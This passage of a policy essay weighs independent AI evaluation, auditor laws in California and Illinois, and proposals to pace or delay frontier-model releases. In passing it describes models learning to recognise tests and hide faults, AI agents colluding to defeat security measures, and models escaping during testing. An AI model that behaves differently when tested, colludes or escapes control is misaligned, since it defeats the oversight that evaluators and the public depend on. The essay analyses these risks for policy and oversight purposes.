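Like the accord, the California laws don't limit how fast anyone develops models, and they don't let the state block a model. They mostly create a supply of trustworthy auditors. Illinois, which requires annual audits of large developers from 2028, may benefit from those auditors before California does.

### Four cases

Even when evaluation works as intended, a model can pass every test and still arrive before safety research has caught up. A government with the power to block releases then has no finding to act on. Whether that matters depends on how reliably the tests find faults. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and the tests catch 80% of these faults and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 20 faulty ones and all 900 sound ones pass, so about 2% of the models that pass are faulty. If models learn to recognise tests and the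 tests catch only 30% of faults, 70 faulty models pass and the share rises to about 7%. A pass is then weak evidence that a model is sound, since only 10% of the models were faulty before testing.

Pacing addresses this case because it gives researchers time to improve the tests. A fixed waiting period works even when nobody suspects a fault. A capability threshold also works if it depends on what the model can do, which is easier to test than whether it will behave well. The drawback is that pacing also delays the nine in ten models without a fault.

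Delaying a release doesn't help when a developer keeps a model from the public but uses it to build the successor, and it may make things worse by hiding the model from outsiders. In June Amodei wrote about blocking release and deployment, which probably would not have covered a model that stayed inside the company, although automated research was one of his four risks. His November proposal also covers training and internal use. A waiting period addresses the case more directly. Embedded evaluators could report this use but couldn't stop it.

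**An evaluator issues a warning and the developer releases the model anyway.** Pacing doesn't help much, because a waiting period ends on schedule whatever the evaluator thinks. This case calls for a power to block the release, which works well when the warning is definite but badly when the evaluator warns that its tests were inconclusive, as Apollo's were for Astra. A government that may block only an unacceptable risk could hardly have blocked Astra on the grounds that three days of testing had settled nothing. Under licensing, OpenAI would have had to wait until the tests settled the question. That protects the public better but costs far more, since testers may need months to settle such a question, if they can settle it at all.

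Pacing can fail because developers agree to wait but nobody can check whether they do. The remedy is evaluators with enough access to see which models a developer's staff are using. Advocates of pacing therefore need independent evaluation, but other supporters of independent evaluation don't need pacing. When a laboratory admits no inspectors, as Chinese ones might not, other developers should promise only a delay they could sustain even if that laboratory didn't wait.

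### Does evaluation lead on to pacing?

People who accept evaluation but oppose pacing may worry that each step makes the next one easier. California gives them some grounds. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, partly because it set strict standards for models based on their size without considering how people used them. Nine days after he signed the two laws on auditors in 2026, he ordered officials to consult experts on further measures: compulsory on-site evaluators, outside verification of companies' safety filings, and an emergency shut-off for frontier models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

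Amodei's position has changed more, and in less time. He backed transparency laws in 2025, asked for mandatory testing with the power to block releases in June 2026, called for pacing in September and proposed a statutory waiting period in November. In June he had also written that frontier models might one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need tougher rules, but that he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence.

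Nothing that Newsom asked the experts to study would limit how fast companies develop models. On-site evaluators would only assess models, and a shut-off is closer to a power to block them. The order also doesn't require anyone to install a shut-off, contrary to NDTV Profit's headline. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) explains that officials only had to report, by 16 November, on whether the law should require one. Other measures have been weakened. The testing period in Trump's June order was cut from 90 days to a month before he signed it, and California's legislature removed the strongest parts of SB 813.

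Accidents seem to push governments towards stricter rules more than earlier rules do. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to agents that worked together to defeat security measures. If evaluators find such faults before they cause harm, the demand for pacing may weaken. Opponents of pacing therefore have reason both to want good evaluation and to fear where it leads. They can also write limits into the law, as Amodei tried to do by restricting the blocking power to four risks.

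### Does evaluation without consequences reassure falsely?

The opposite worry is that evaluation will have no consequences and that companies will use it to look safe. The accord is open to this criticism. The day after the signing, before any auditor could have reported under it, Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in what the laboratories are building. A customer who hears that outsiders audit a model may assume that somebody would have stopped it if it were dangerous, but the auditors have no power to do so.

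California's legislators took the danger of implied endorsement seriously enough to require the state to post a notice that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read it.

Evaluators have had some effect without the power to compel developers to act. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, and METR and AISI have published findings that the developers described more favourably or later. In each case, the evaluators could tell somebody outside the company at least part of what they found. The criticism therefore applies to the accord, which sends the auditor's report only to the board, but much less to METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

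Lawmakers could reduce the problem at little cost by requiring developers to publish each evaluator's conclusion, along with their reply, before release. A determined company could still release a model against an evaluator's advice, but its customers and their lawyers would know that it had done so.

### Slowing release but not development

The Observer column proposes a compromise in which only release would have to wait for thorough tests. Either regulators would run the tests, or the laboratories would agree on a common framework and have rivals or independent bodies apply it.

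The advantages of this position are that it matches what Musk says he expects, needs no agreement to restrict research, and would give testers like Apollo more than three days. It may also suit people who worry about Chinese developers copying American models. Its weakest part seems to be letting rivals test each other's models, since a company could learn secrets from a competitor's model or benefit from giving it a failing result.

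The column's comparison with drugs leaves out what developers do with models inside the laboratory. A rule about release would not have affected the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face or Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview.

Slowing releases but not development therefore makes sense if the main worry is that criminals will misuse a product or that its faults will harm customers. It does little to prevent a model from escaping during testing or accelerating research beyond anyone's control. It could even increase those dangers, because longer tests would let the models inside the laboratories get further ahead of the ones that outsiders had examined.
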